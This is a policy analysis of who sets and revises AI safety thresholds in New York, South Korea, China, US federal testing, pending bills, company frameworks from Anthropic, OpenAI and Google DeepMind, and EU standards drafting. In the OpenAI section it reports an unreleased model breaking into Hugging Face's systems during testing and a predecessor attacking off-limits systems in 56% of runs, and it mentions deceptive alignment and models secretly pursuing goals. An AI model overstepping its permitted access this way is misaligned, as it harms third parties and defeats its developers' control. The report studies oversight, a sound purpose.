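New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to match California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. She objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

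The original bill counted a company as a large developer if it had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. Under the agreed changes, it needs annual revenue of more than $500 million, according to another law firm, Jones Walker.

The amended law still depends on a model exceeding 10²⁶ operations, so AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* is only partly right to describe the change as a shift from a compute-based to a revenue-based threshold. The change affects which companies above that line have the heaviest duties. A start-up that had raised $3 billion, spent $1 billion of it on training and sold nothing yet would have been a large developer under the original bill. It wouldn't be one under the amended law, although its model could be just as dangerous as one from a company with customers.

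The amendment also had advantages. Companies can use much the same documents in New York and California because the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is easier for a state to check than spending on computing power, which a company can divide among projects in various ways.

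The Senate passed the amendment on 28 January 2026, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and the governor signed it on 27 March, just over three months after she approved the original bill. Other amendments may not pass as quickly, because the governor could have vetoed the bill and had already agreed the outcome with the legislature. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company ever had to comply with the original definition.

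New York has a regulator with more power than California's Department of Technology. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, according to the alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes these as rules "to implement" the act. The office could probably specify how companies should count computation or what a report must contain. Changing the compute threshold would almost certainly require another act of the legislature, because a regulator generally can't overrule a number in a statute.

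### South Korea: a threshold set by decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which the National Assembly doesn't vote on. The Ministry of Science and ICT drafts the decree, the public can comment, and the cabinet must approve it before the president issues it.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, dates the first draft of the decree to 8 September 2025 and criticises the law for imposing "blunt obligations such as labeling and compute thresholds". Others asked the ministry to suspend the new duties altogether. That December, Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025) reported that the ministry had refused and would keep the decree largely as drafted, but had promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines. The Act and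 the decree both took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, about four and a half months after the first draft.

South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training computation. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that operators of systems above it may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. The ministry said it had considered advances in technology and foreign practice, including the American 10²⁶ standard. President Trump had revoked the federal order containing that standard months before the ministry issued its draft, and California enacted its own version three weeks after the draft.

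In choosing 10²⁶, the ministry seems to have relied more on what other governments had done than on an analysis of how much computation makes a model dangerous. That doesn't make it a bad choice, since using the same figure as California spares companies from preparing for another threshold.

The ministry can also adjust who is covered through a safety notice. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that combines the compute threshold with additional risk criteria. Such a notice ranks below the decree, and a ministry can usually revise one without going back to the cabinet. The ministry may therefore be able to exempt a harmless model or clarify which systems are risky enough without changing the 10²⁶ figure.

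### China: pass marks written by a standards committee

Under interim measures in force since August 2023, China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to have a service assessed if it could influence public opinion. China does not use a compute threshold to decide which AI models to regulate. The measures set broad duties, and a cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes the tests. The committee works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

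In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document with the kind of numbers that the EU's Article 15 leaves out. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its system must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of the harmless ones. If more than 5% of a sample from a data source is illegal or harmful, the company must not train on that source. Much of what counts as harmful is political, such as content that undermines the state's authority, so these tests serve censorship as well as safety.

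A national standard on the same subject followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. China classes it as recommended, not mandatory, but a company that ignores it risks failing the regulator's assessment. In practice, it is therefore similar to a harmonised standard in the EU, though the government has far more control over the standards committee.

TC260 took fourteen months to turn its technical document into a national standard. It could publish the technical document quickly because such documents don't need the approvals that a national standard does. Companies then used the document while the committee prepared the standard. Companies in the EU can't use JTC 21's drafts this way because the drafts have no legal effect.

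### The US testing framework of 2026

Since 2026 the US federal government has again been examining the most advanced models, this time before release and without a published threshold. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, does most of this work. The blogger stephenvantran (2026) writes in *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator* that in May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic revised agreements they had signed in 2024.

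A US executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out any licensing requirement. But in October 2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Competitors that saw this are unlikely to treat the testing as optional.

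In November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models it covers, what result would count as a failure or whether officials have changed the criteria. Some tests are kept secret for good reason, since a detailed test for help with biological weapons could be useful to an attacker. That reason doesn't apply to the rule for deciding which models the government tests.

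The White House has also created a Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it (*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). A week later, they reported that the group had commissioned a report on AI risks at its first meeting and asked an official to set up incident reporting (*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By early December, it had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). An arrangement like this can change much faster than a regulation, and this administration or the next could drop it just as easily.

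### Who would set the rules under the bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give federal oversight a statutory basis, but none had become law by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who would write the technical requirements and who would run the tests.

#### FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and a Republican colleague proposed it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. It then sorts developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three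 years:

| Category | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

An earlier draft bill set its threshold at more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the LessWrong post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. The July version would cover more companies that spend heavily on AI before they earn much, though a start-up with no revenue would still avoid the extra duties.

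A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them every year. The Under Secretary would also license private organisations to assess the very large developers. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods in its licence application, and could lose the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. Private assessors would therefore supply much of the technical detail, and the government would check it.

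The most unusual provision would require the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years but allow the official only to raise them. Yet the July bill also required the official to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If better algorithms gave models below the 10²⁶ threshold dangerous abilities, the Under Secretary could not lower it in response.

A rule that allows officials only to raise the threshold protects small developers from an official who wants to expand the agency's reach, and leaves any expansion to Congress. But the July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. If smaller models had become dangerous, neither the federal regulator nor California could have extended the rules to cover them.

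Trahan has since revised the bill, which no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards.

#### MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator's conditions for approval would become the technical requirements that matter most. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent organisations for testing. Hashim and colleagues say it would formalise what the Trump administration already does. One difference is that companies could cite a statute when disputing a decision.

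#### SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and followed it with a discussion draft. Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties. Jacobs says it is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

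The government would set the safety standards and place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. CAISI could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources it uses to develop them. This would be a new kind of threshold, because it would apply to the speed of progress as well as to the finished model. CAISI would have to decide how to measure that speed.

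The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar blueprint, argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a government testing requirement works only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI would have some time to recruit, since most of the measures would start only after 18 months. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would be about eleven times bigger by then.

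### Thresholds and changes compared

| Threshold | Who can change it | Method of change | Changes by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls: speed score of 4,800, or 1,600 with high density | BIS | Interim final rule | One recalibration, in 2023 |
| US Executive Order 14110: 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Secretary, until the revocation | Regulation | No recalibration; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
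| US diffusion rule: 10²⁶ operations for private model weights | BIS, until the withdrawal | Export rule, with an automatic exemption tied to open models | No recalibration; BIS withdrew the rule in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53: 10²⁶ operations, and $500 million in revenue for large developers | Legislature and governor, with advice from the Department of Technology | New statute | None known |
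| New York's RAISE Act: 10²⁶ operations, and $500 million in revenue for large developers | Legislature and governor | New statute | One recalibration, in March 2026, before the law took effect |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: 10²⁶ FLOP | President and cabinet, on the ministry's proposal | Amended decree | None known |
| China's generative AI tests: pass marks such as 95% correct refusals | TC260 drafts; the national standards authorities approve | New edition of the standard | One new text, in 2025, which turned the technical document into a national standard |
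| US testing framework of 2026: criteria unpublished | The administration | Unpublished | Unknown |

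## Which safety thresholds do AI developers set and revise themselves?

A compute threshold determines which developers have extra duties. What those developers must do depends largely on capability thresholds, most of which the companies write themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published a safety framework.

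Companies began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in 2023. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to have one, and companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code of practice commit to writing one. In both cases, the company decides how dangerous a model must be before stronger safeguards apply.

### What a framework must contain

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to define "systemic risk tiers" for the dangers it identifies. These are measurable levels of capability, and at least one must be higher than the company's model has reached. The company must also explain how it decides, with a safety margin, whether a risk is acceptable, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

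The code requires every signatory to assess the same four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation. But one company's second biological tier could start when a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, and another's when it can help an expert design a new one. Both companies could comply if they can justify their choices.

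Measure 1.1 also requires a signatory to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The signatory can give a range of dates or a probability, and it must explain its assumptions. For example, a company whose best model is at the second cyber tier might estimate a 50% chance of reaching the third within nine months. The AI Office could then ask whether the safeguards for the third tier will be ready. The Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets the companies, discussed this requirement on 27 March 2026.

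Forecasts also make it harder for a company to redefine a tier unnoticed, because the AI Office can compare the new definition with the old forecast. They are less useful if the company sets its next tier very high from the start, since it can then truthfully forecast that the tier is years away.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets three risk tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. For harmful manipulation, it defines no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". The code appears to require tiers for all four named risks, so the AI Office could reasonably ask why manipulation has none. The framework also contains no forecasts, but it is only the public summary of what OpenAI prepares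 under the code.

SB 53 is less detailed. A large developer must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and who is responsible inside the company. A California State Assembly committee strengthened the bill in 2025 by requiring capability thresholds, but the law doesn't specify their levels. It does specify how much harm counts as catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from one incident.

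#### Legal frameworks and voluntary ones

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU code. It keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most severe risks, which it defines as those that could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

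A company with separate voluntary and regulatory documents can weaken the voluntary one without changing the one it wrote for regulators. The regulatory document can also be stricter. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but it still has to assess manipulation because the EU code lists it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and the policy was in its ninth version by July 2026. Early versions used "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

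| Version | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can replicate and adapt by itself triggers stronger safeguards | The same ability triggers more testing | At the level first chosen, the ability didn't justify those safeguards | Loosened |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests after three months of improvements to a model | Full tests after six months | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests | Loosened |
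| 2.0, October 2024 | No threshold for speeding up AI research | A new threshold | Rapid progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks | Tightened |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level by the time a model reaches the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Capabilities don't fall into neat levels | Loosened |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | A new threshold | To clarify when a model needs more than the third level of safeguards | Tightened |
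| 2.2, May 2025 | Third-level security excludes only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk is small | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations | A company that pauses alone may leave less careful rivals in the lead | Loosened |
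| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust has no power over outside reviews | The trust can request a review and must approve the reviewers | None in the changelog | Tightened |
| 3.4, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see full risk reports | At least 200 employees see them; the others get a lightly redacted version | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share widely | Loosened |

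Some of these changes came soon after a rule became inconvenient. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that its tests in one area weren't designed to show the required safety buffer, a sixfold gap between the current model and a dangerous one. The same update lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal, which is plausible, since three days hardly matter. It changed its rule on insider security on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied its third-level safeguards to a model.

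#### The end of the unilateral promise to pause

Before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required the company to pause if it couldn't keep the risk from its own models acceptable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally".

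Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two cases, both limited to models that could automate AI research on a very large scale. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Second, it will delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse. Neither promise applies if even one serious competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic no longer has to pause, but says it might.

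The new policy added a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. These duties make a decision to proceed more visible, whereas the old rule could have prevented it.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating the work of entry-level AI researchers, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. The new policy has no threshold at that level. It keeps the old threshold's main requirement, that Anthropic explain the risk of a model secretly pursuing its own goals, and applies it to models more generally.

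#### Defining automated research

The threshold that remains is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic defines a dramatic speed-up as twice the normal rate. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms each improve AI threefold in a normal year:

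normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

twice the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

An 81-fold improvement in one year would therefore count. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress at its earlier rate. For example, if progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools kept it at ninefold, they would have doubled the rate compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the overall rate would be no faster than before.

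Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady rate doesn't indicate. The reasoning is sound for that purpose, but it narrows the threshold, so a model that did half the work of AI research might not cross it. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had already changed the definition in April.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

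OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework. The first, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below.

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI can release a model with High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

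OpenAI's old limit of "medium" applied to the risk left after safeguards, while its new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards. OpenAI could release a very capable model under either version if its safeguards worked, but the new version no longer requires the safeguarded model to achieve a fixed score. Fortune (2025) made the change look bigger than it was by describing it as a willingness to release high-risk models. OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no practical role.

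The thresholds themselves moved in both directions:

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Critical if a model can exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Critical if it can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tightened, because a model can cross the line sooner |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Critical if a model enables anyone to make a known weapon | Critical only for highly dangerous new threats or full automation; help for novices counts as High | Loosened |
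| Automated AI research | Critical if a model can do AI research by itself, such as finding a way to halve the computation needed | Critical if it is a superhuman researcher or makes progress five times faster for several months | Loosened |
| Persuasion | One of the four tracked areas | No longer covered | Loosened |

OpenAI said it made most of these changes because it had redefined Critical as an unprecedented kind of threat. It removed persuasion because the harm didn't fit its definition of severe, and said society as a whole would have to deal with many of the risks.

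OpenAI also added a clause allowing it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions narrow the clause, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

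#### The first model to cross a Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security controls, but let other work continue. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model had crossed the Critical threshold and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

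OpenAI's framework called for a halt until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It hadn't done so when Astra reached that level, so it was writing the missing safeguards while some of the work they covered continued. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether the new controls met a Critical standard, which OpenAI also judged.

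The evidence on Astra was substantial. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But the framework doesn't specify a minimum refusal rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the 91.5% result met an existing standard or was used to help set one.

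Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming, but the safety news OpenAI posted between 7 October and 9 November doesn't include one. The 2023 version made a dedicated preparedness team responsible for maintaining the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says it still exists.

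### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In May 2024, these levels covered autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

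Google DeepMind tightened its Frontier Safety Framework with two additions in 2025. In February it added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. In September it added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion.

In the September version, Google DeepMind (2025) also rewrote the existing levels, saying it had "sharpened" them to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. A sharper definition can be easier to test, but it can also exclude less extreme dangers that the old wording covered. The company seems to have noticed this gap, because in April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas alongside the critical ones.

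*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter post by frontierrisk, considers the April update an improvement, mainly because of its new levels and stricter security standard. The post criticises the new governance section as thin and says the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Should developers be able to move their own thresholds?

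The companies have a good case for revising the early thresholds, which were partly guesswork. OpenAI called its own "speculative" in 2023. Anthropic chose self-replication as a trigger before it knew how dangerous the ability was at that level, and keeping a trigger it no longer believed in would have diverted effort from more serious risks. In 2024 Anthropic also stopped committing to particular tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

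Their argument about rivals is harder to assess. Anthropic fears that if careful companies stop, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do useful safety research. The danger is real, but Anthropic acknowledged when it dropped its promise that this situation "has not yet arisen". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation for that decision. Any company in a race can make the same argument about rivals, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic itself concludes that outside bodies should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

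Critics object mainly to developers deciding their own thresholds and to the timing of those decisions. A developer learns most about a threshold as its model approaches it, which is also when the threshold becomes burdensome. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with building real safeguards and persuading other companies to write frameworks, but complains that it changed requirements "when inconvenient" and has now largely given up hard commitments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on a rationalist forum, argues that the 2025 text isn't much of a commitment because it is too vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

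The record supports the critics more on what developers commit to do when a model crosses a threshold than on how they define the threshold. OpenAI had a strong incentive to redefine Critical cyber capability in August 2026, but it applied the 2025 wording, declared the threshold crossed and accepted a delay. The weak point was its rule about what to do after that. Anthropic's biggest change was also to what it promised to do when a model became too dangerous.

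A company could answer much of this criticism by applying a looser rule only to models it hasn't started training. It could still correct a bad threshold, but the change wouldn't apply to the model that had just reached it.

### What regulators can do about a weakened framework

Signatories to the EU code must give the AI Office their unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it. They must explain each change in a changelog, reassess the framework at least every twelve months and keep it "state-of-the-art". The AI Office can therefore see when a company changes a threshold and ask it to justify the change, but it doesn't approve frameworks in advance.

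Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had stronger tools. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists them as requests for information, access to models and recalls. The AI Act also lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's evaluation of the model gives serious grounds for concern. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

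None of these powers lets the AI Office write a company's tiers. If a developer raised its biological threshold just before releasing a model, the office could argue that the new tier did not meet the code's requirement to be "appropriate", but it would need experts to explain why the old one was better. Testing the model might be more effective, because evidence that it helps novices make a weapon would matter whatever threshold the company had set.

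The AI Office has begun to use its influence through formal requests for information and the July guidance, reported by CADE, on clauses about rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains such a clause but its legal framework doesn't, so the office would first have to establish which document governed a decision. The Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents could lead to a challenge if the answers are poor.

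California has less power over the content of developers' frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, says it imposes fines on companies that break the commitments in their frameworks. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. For a developer just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, one maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

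SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its published rules or lying about them, but generally not for replacing them with weaker ones. A developer that expects not to meet a threshold's requirements can lower them, publicly explain why, and then comply with the new version. The explanation may still embarrass the developer, and a false explanation would be illegal.

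## Who takes part in the drafting, and how much weight do developers have?

AI developers write their safety frameworks alone, but they share the drafting of harmonised standards with consultants, academics, officials and campaigners. There is no official count of who sits on JTC 21, the committee that drafts the standards for the AI Act, and two unofficial counts differ on whether industry has a majority.

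Headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because only national standards bodies vote, a few experts write most of the text, and large companies can afford to take part in several countries at once.

### Two counts of JTC 21

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published the first count in January 2025, in *Bias baked in*. It found 143 people who claimed online to belong to JTC 21 or whom others described as involved.

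| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. When the group asked about these figures, the European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and put the number of registered experts at more than 200.

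Thirteen months later, the Commission gave the European Ombudsman a different account, based on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. The Commission said the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts, but it didn't give the exact share or the number of people who answered. The full results are on CEN and CENELEC's online platform, which outsiders can't use.

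The Commission has no official statistics that show how much weight developers have in the drafting. Its staff can see the membership list, which gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

#### Why the counts disagree

Classification alone could explain the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with industry, but a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire might well tick "independent". Counting just seven of the 24 consultants as independent would cut industry's share to 71 of 143 people, slightly less than half. Counting all 24 that way would cut it to 38%.

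Neither classification is obviously right. A consultant might work for a large AI developer, for hospitals or for nobody with a stake in the standard. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so outsiders can't tell which is the case. Deloitte and Ernst & Young, for example, each have several people on the committee, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not establish which clients they represented.

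The campaign group's sample may also be skewed, because the group found most of the names by searching LinkedIn. The group sees no reason to assume a bias in what people report about themselves, but consultants have more to gain than civil servants from advertising a seat on the committee, since it can win them customers. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members, the sample missed 57 of them. Industry's share of the full committee would then be 39% if none of the 57 worked for companies or consultancies, and 68% if all of them did.

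The questionnaire could be skewed the other way, because the task group behind it exists to broaden participation and experts who care about that may have been more likely to reply. Membership may also have changed between the two counts, since EU grants were helping to recruit experts from civil society, universities and small companies.

On this evidence, industry and its consultants probably make up about half of JTC 21, but neither count is good enough to show that either side has a majority.

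#### Which companies take part

Industry includes more than AI developers, and companies' interests differ. More than half of the 54 company representatives worked for European firms, in fields ranging from medical devices to telecoms, and most of these firms had only one person on the committee. DEKRA, which had two, earns money by testing and certifying products, so it might welcome stricter tests that a developer would oppose.

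Nearly a quarter of the company representatives, about 13 people, worked for American firms. Civil society as a whole had roughly as many representatives. Microsoft and IBM had four each, Amazon two and Google at least one. Huawei, the only Chinese company in the sample, had four.

### How national committees decide the votes

When a draft standard comes to a vote, each national body takes the position its members agreed in a "mirror committee". A company that wants to influence the result therefore has to persuade people in many countries. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company with branches in several EU countries can join the national body in each. It pays a membership fee and can then ask to join the national delegation.

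A few national standards bodies publish their membership lists, so the figures for them are more reliable than those for JTC 21. Industry has more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, including 30 of the 52 in the Netherlands. Civil society has 4% of the places in France and two of the 89 in the United Kingdom. These three countries may not be typical of the 34 with a vote, but France's standards body is among the most influential.

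The inclusiveness task group's questionnaire covered the experts in JTC 21's working groups, not the members of these national committees. Even if industry is now a minority among the people drafting the standards, it could still have a majority in the committees that decide how countries vote.

Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A delegation's leader must present the position agreed at home but has some freedom in how to do so. "The real influence is in how you say things," one anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory, explaining that a delegate can support a proposal half-heartedly or abstain in a way that leads others to object.

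#### One company, several countries

Another anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries make very similar points, and then realising that they "all have the same line manager". Dornier, who spoke on the record, had seen an expert defend a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company. Meeting participants hear only a speaker's name and country, so they may mistake one company's view for agreement among several countries.

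These accounts are evidence that companies coordinate across delegations, but they don't show how often companies do this or whether it changes the result. Some of the campaign group's sources also suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. That claim is harder to check because the consultants don't have to name their clients.

### Who writes and who chairs

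In the working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. Work on a standard often starts with an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says companies submit their internal policies at this stage and that those that already have one "can set the frame".

Suppose a company checks its recruitment system for bias once a year, and the working group adopts that policy as its first draft. An expert who wants monthly checks then has to persuade the group to change the text. The company only has to defend it, which is usually easier because the group works by consensus.

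Few people write the standards. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty members follow the work and at most five do the writing. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 the two bodies concentrated the work further by asking JTC 21 to set up a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This was a sensible way to save time, because newcomers would have needed months to learn the material, but it favoured organisations that had been able to pay for regular participation from the start.

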